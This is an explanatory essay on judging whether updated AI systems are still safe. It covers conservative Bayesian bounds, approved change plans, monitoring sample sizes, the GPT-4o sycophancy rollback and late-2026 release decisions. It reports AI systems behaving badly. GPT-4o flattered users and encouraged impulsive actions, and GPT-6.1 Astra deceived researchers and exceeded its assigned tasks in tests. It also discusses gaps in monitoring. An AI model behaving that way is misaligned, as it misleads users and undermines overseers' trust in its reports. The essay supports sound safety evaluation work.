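In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as test results come in. Few people can justify such a complete set of beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only a few beliefs and calculates the worst result consistent with them. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to a new version believed to be no worse than the old one.

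In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on at most 1 in 1,000 requests, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old. The chance that both beliefs are true is at least 90% − 1% = 89%. To be conservative, the method assumes that the new version fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 requests in that case, and that it always fails in the remaining 11% of cases. Before any tests of the new version, its failure probability is therefore at worst

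0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 11.1%.

Even a few clean tests rule out a system that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is a failure rate z that is high enough to matter but low enough to have escaped the tests. After n clean tests, the result is

[0.89 × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × z × (1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.89 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × (1 − z)ⁿ],

with z set to whatever value makes this highest. For 10 tests, z is 9.6% and the result is 0.51%.

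The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence that the new version is no worse. The 56% column is based on ODCV-Bench, the test of rule-breaking by agents, where the violation rate fell in five of nine model upgrades.

| Clean tests of the new version | 99% confident | 90% confident | 56% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 11.1% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.51% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.101% | 0.104% | 0.124% |
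| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.102% |

The old record helps most when the new version has had few tests. Ten clean tests alone would give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. After 10,000 clean tests, the old record is no longer useful, because those tests alone give an upper bound of 0.03%, while this method can never give one below the 0.1% that the assessor was willing to claim for the old version. That limit disappears only if the assessor thinks the old version might be perfect, which can be reasonable for a simple shutdown program but not for a language model.

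For rare failures, confidence in the update matters more than the quality of the old record. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on at most 1 in a million requests. After 10,000 clean tests, the worst case for the new version is about 5 in a million with 90% confidence in the update, and about 25 in a million with 56% confidence. Doubt about the update accounts for nearly all of the increase over 1 in a million.

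#### Where the confidence comes from

To decide how confident to be that an update hasn't made a system worse, Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. The design of some changes also justifies a lot of confidence. For example, if engineers add an independent safety device to an unchanged system, the new system should fail only in cases where the old one also failed.

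A filter that only refuses requests works the same way, since it can remove harmful answers but not create them. This doesn't hold for a filter that reroutes requests, because the fallback model may be less safe than the main one. If a developer loosens a filter, there is no reason to expect the system to stay as safe.

An update with new weights justifies less confidence in earlier test results, as the mixed results in ODCV-Bench and Claude Fable 5.1's regression on the API suggest. Some of the nine changes in ODCV-Bench were probably noise, so 56% is a rough figure, but a developer would need better evidence than these results to claim 90%.

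#### Two ways to be too optimistic

Littlewood and colleagues show that using everything the assessor believes about the old version as the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the old version's failure probability averages about 0.1%. After 100,000 clean tests of the new version, this approach estimates 9 failures per million requests, while the worst case is 26 per million. The update may have removed only serious faults that testing would have exposed anyway, in which case the clean tests are weaker evidence about the faults that remain.

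A longer record for the old version can also lower worst-case confidence in the new one. In an example with numbers based on self-driving cars, Salako and colleagues found that this confidence peaked at roughly 460 to 530 million clean runs of the old version, then fell. The assessor in the example was 95% sure that the new version was no worse than the old. In the worst case, all of the remaining 5% doubt falls on the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one isn't. Each further clean run of the old version makes that possibility more likely.

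### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that use AI, because manufacturers want to keep improving them after approval. It addresses this with predetermined change control plans. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their possible effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each.

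The manufacturer may make only the changes in the plan and must make them in the way the plan describes, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. Healthcare Dive reports that the changes must also stay within the device's intended use. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes.

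Under such a plan, the manufacturer chooses the test before the new version exists, so it can't pick one that the new version happens to pass. A similar plan could work for a language model's filters. For example, a developer might commit in advance to narrowing its biology filter only if the new filter still catches at least 99% of a set of harmful requests that the old one caught. This would have required Anthropic to measure how many harmful requests its old biology filter caught but its August 2026 filter missed.

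The scheme is poorly suited to new weights because nobody can list in advance how retraining will change a general assistant's answers. The assistant also has no single intended use that would limit those changes.

### Monitoring between full tests

Zhao recommends light monitoring between full rounds of testing. A developer could send the same set of prompts to the live system every day and count the failures. This might also reveal unintended changes, such as the bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning.

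The number of prompts needed to detect a rise from a known rate p₀ to a higher rate p₁ is about

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The value 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 1.282 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real rise. The figures in the table are for a developer that sends 2,000 benign and 2,000 harmful prompts a day.

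| Change | 5% chance of a false alarm | 0.1% chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal rises from 1% to 2% | 1,200 prompts (under a day) | 2,400 prompts (just over a day) |
| Harmful compliance rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 120,000 prompts (two months) | 240,000 prompts (four months) |

Both rates double, but detecting the doubling takes 100 times as many prompts for the rate that starts 100 times lower. At the 5% setting, it takes about 12/p₀ prompts, where p₀ is the starting rate. The stricter setting is more realistic for a daily check, because a 5% chance of a false alarm each day means about 18 false alarms a year.

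Between 9 June and 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed Fable's weights, filters or fallback five times, and only the last gap between changes, of 69 days, was longer than two months. Two-month monitoring would therefore usually still have been collecting data on one configuration when the next replaced it. During 60 days of monitoring, a service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a day would have given about 600 extra harmful answers.

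The difference in detection times could also push developers towards looser safeguards. They would learn of needless refusals within a day, from the monitoring and users' complaints, but might not learn of a small rise in harmful answers before the next release. A team that responds to every problem it sees would then loosen its filters more often than it tightens them.

Repeating a fixed set of prompts can also miss failures that new prompts could find. Suppose an update makes the system fail every time on 1 in 10,000 harmful prompts. A fixed set of 2,000 has only an 18% chance of including one of them, and running it for two months doesn't improve that chance. If the set does include one, it will fail every day from the update onwards, and a tester who compares results prompt by prompt can notice it at once. The estimate of 120,000 prompts therefore assumes either that the prompts are new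 or that failures occur at random.

Developers can detect a rise in failures sooner by testing with harder prompts. If a system fails on 5% of a set of difficult jailbreaks, a rise to 10% would show after about 220 attempts. The developer would learn that the system had become easier to jailbreak, but not how often it now fails in ordinary use.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Monitoring and testing can detect only what they measure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

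The update had gone through several checks, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities and behaviour | Generally good | Too narrow to detect sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | People often like flattery |
| Safety tests | Did not stop the launch | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
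| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |

OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and its researchers were studying related problems, but its launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy. When favorable measurements conflicted with testers' impressions, the company went with the measurements, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

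The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided training. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately can miss such an effect, which is a reason to retest the complete system. The user trial was also a poor check on the added ratings, because it too relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval in training would also do well in the trial.

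OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear from users' reactions and other signals. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it still had a version with a known record. OpenAI could detect the problem quickly because the change was large and affected ordinary conversations. A rise in help with weapons from 1 to 2 in 10,000 requests would probably not have shown up over a weekend.

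Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and the user trial looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for some users. It concluded that no launch was "small" and said it would announce even subtle updates.

### Release decisions in late 2026

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but canceled the release in September. In internal tests, the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

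OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is a change from the spring of 2025, when it used its deception tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches. The decision also shows that the company didn't treat one version's clean launch as sufficient evidence for the next. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. But that explanation includes no number, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether earlier releases would have passed.

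In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Without a target for missed harmful requests and another for false alarms, nobody outside the company can check whether the filters have improved enough.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, has more explicit rules about changes. Signatories whose models could pose large-scale risks must explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider those risks acceptable. They must update this explanation if something seriously undermines it, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. If a signatory makes such a change on purpose, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model.

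The Code also relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. Conservative Bayesian inference uses a similar belief, that a new version is no worse than the old one, but the Code doesn't require the company to assign that belief a probability. Each company sets its own limits for acceptable risk, so although the Code specifies when a company must reassess a changed model, it sets no common failure rate at which the company must hold the model back.
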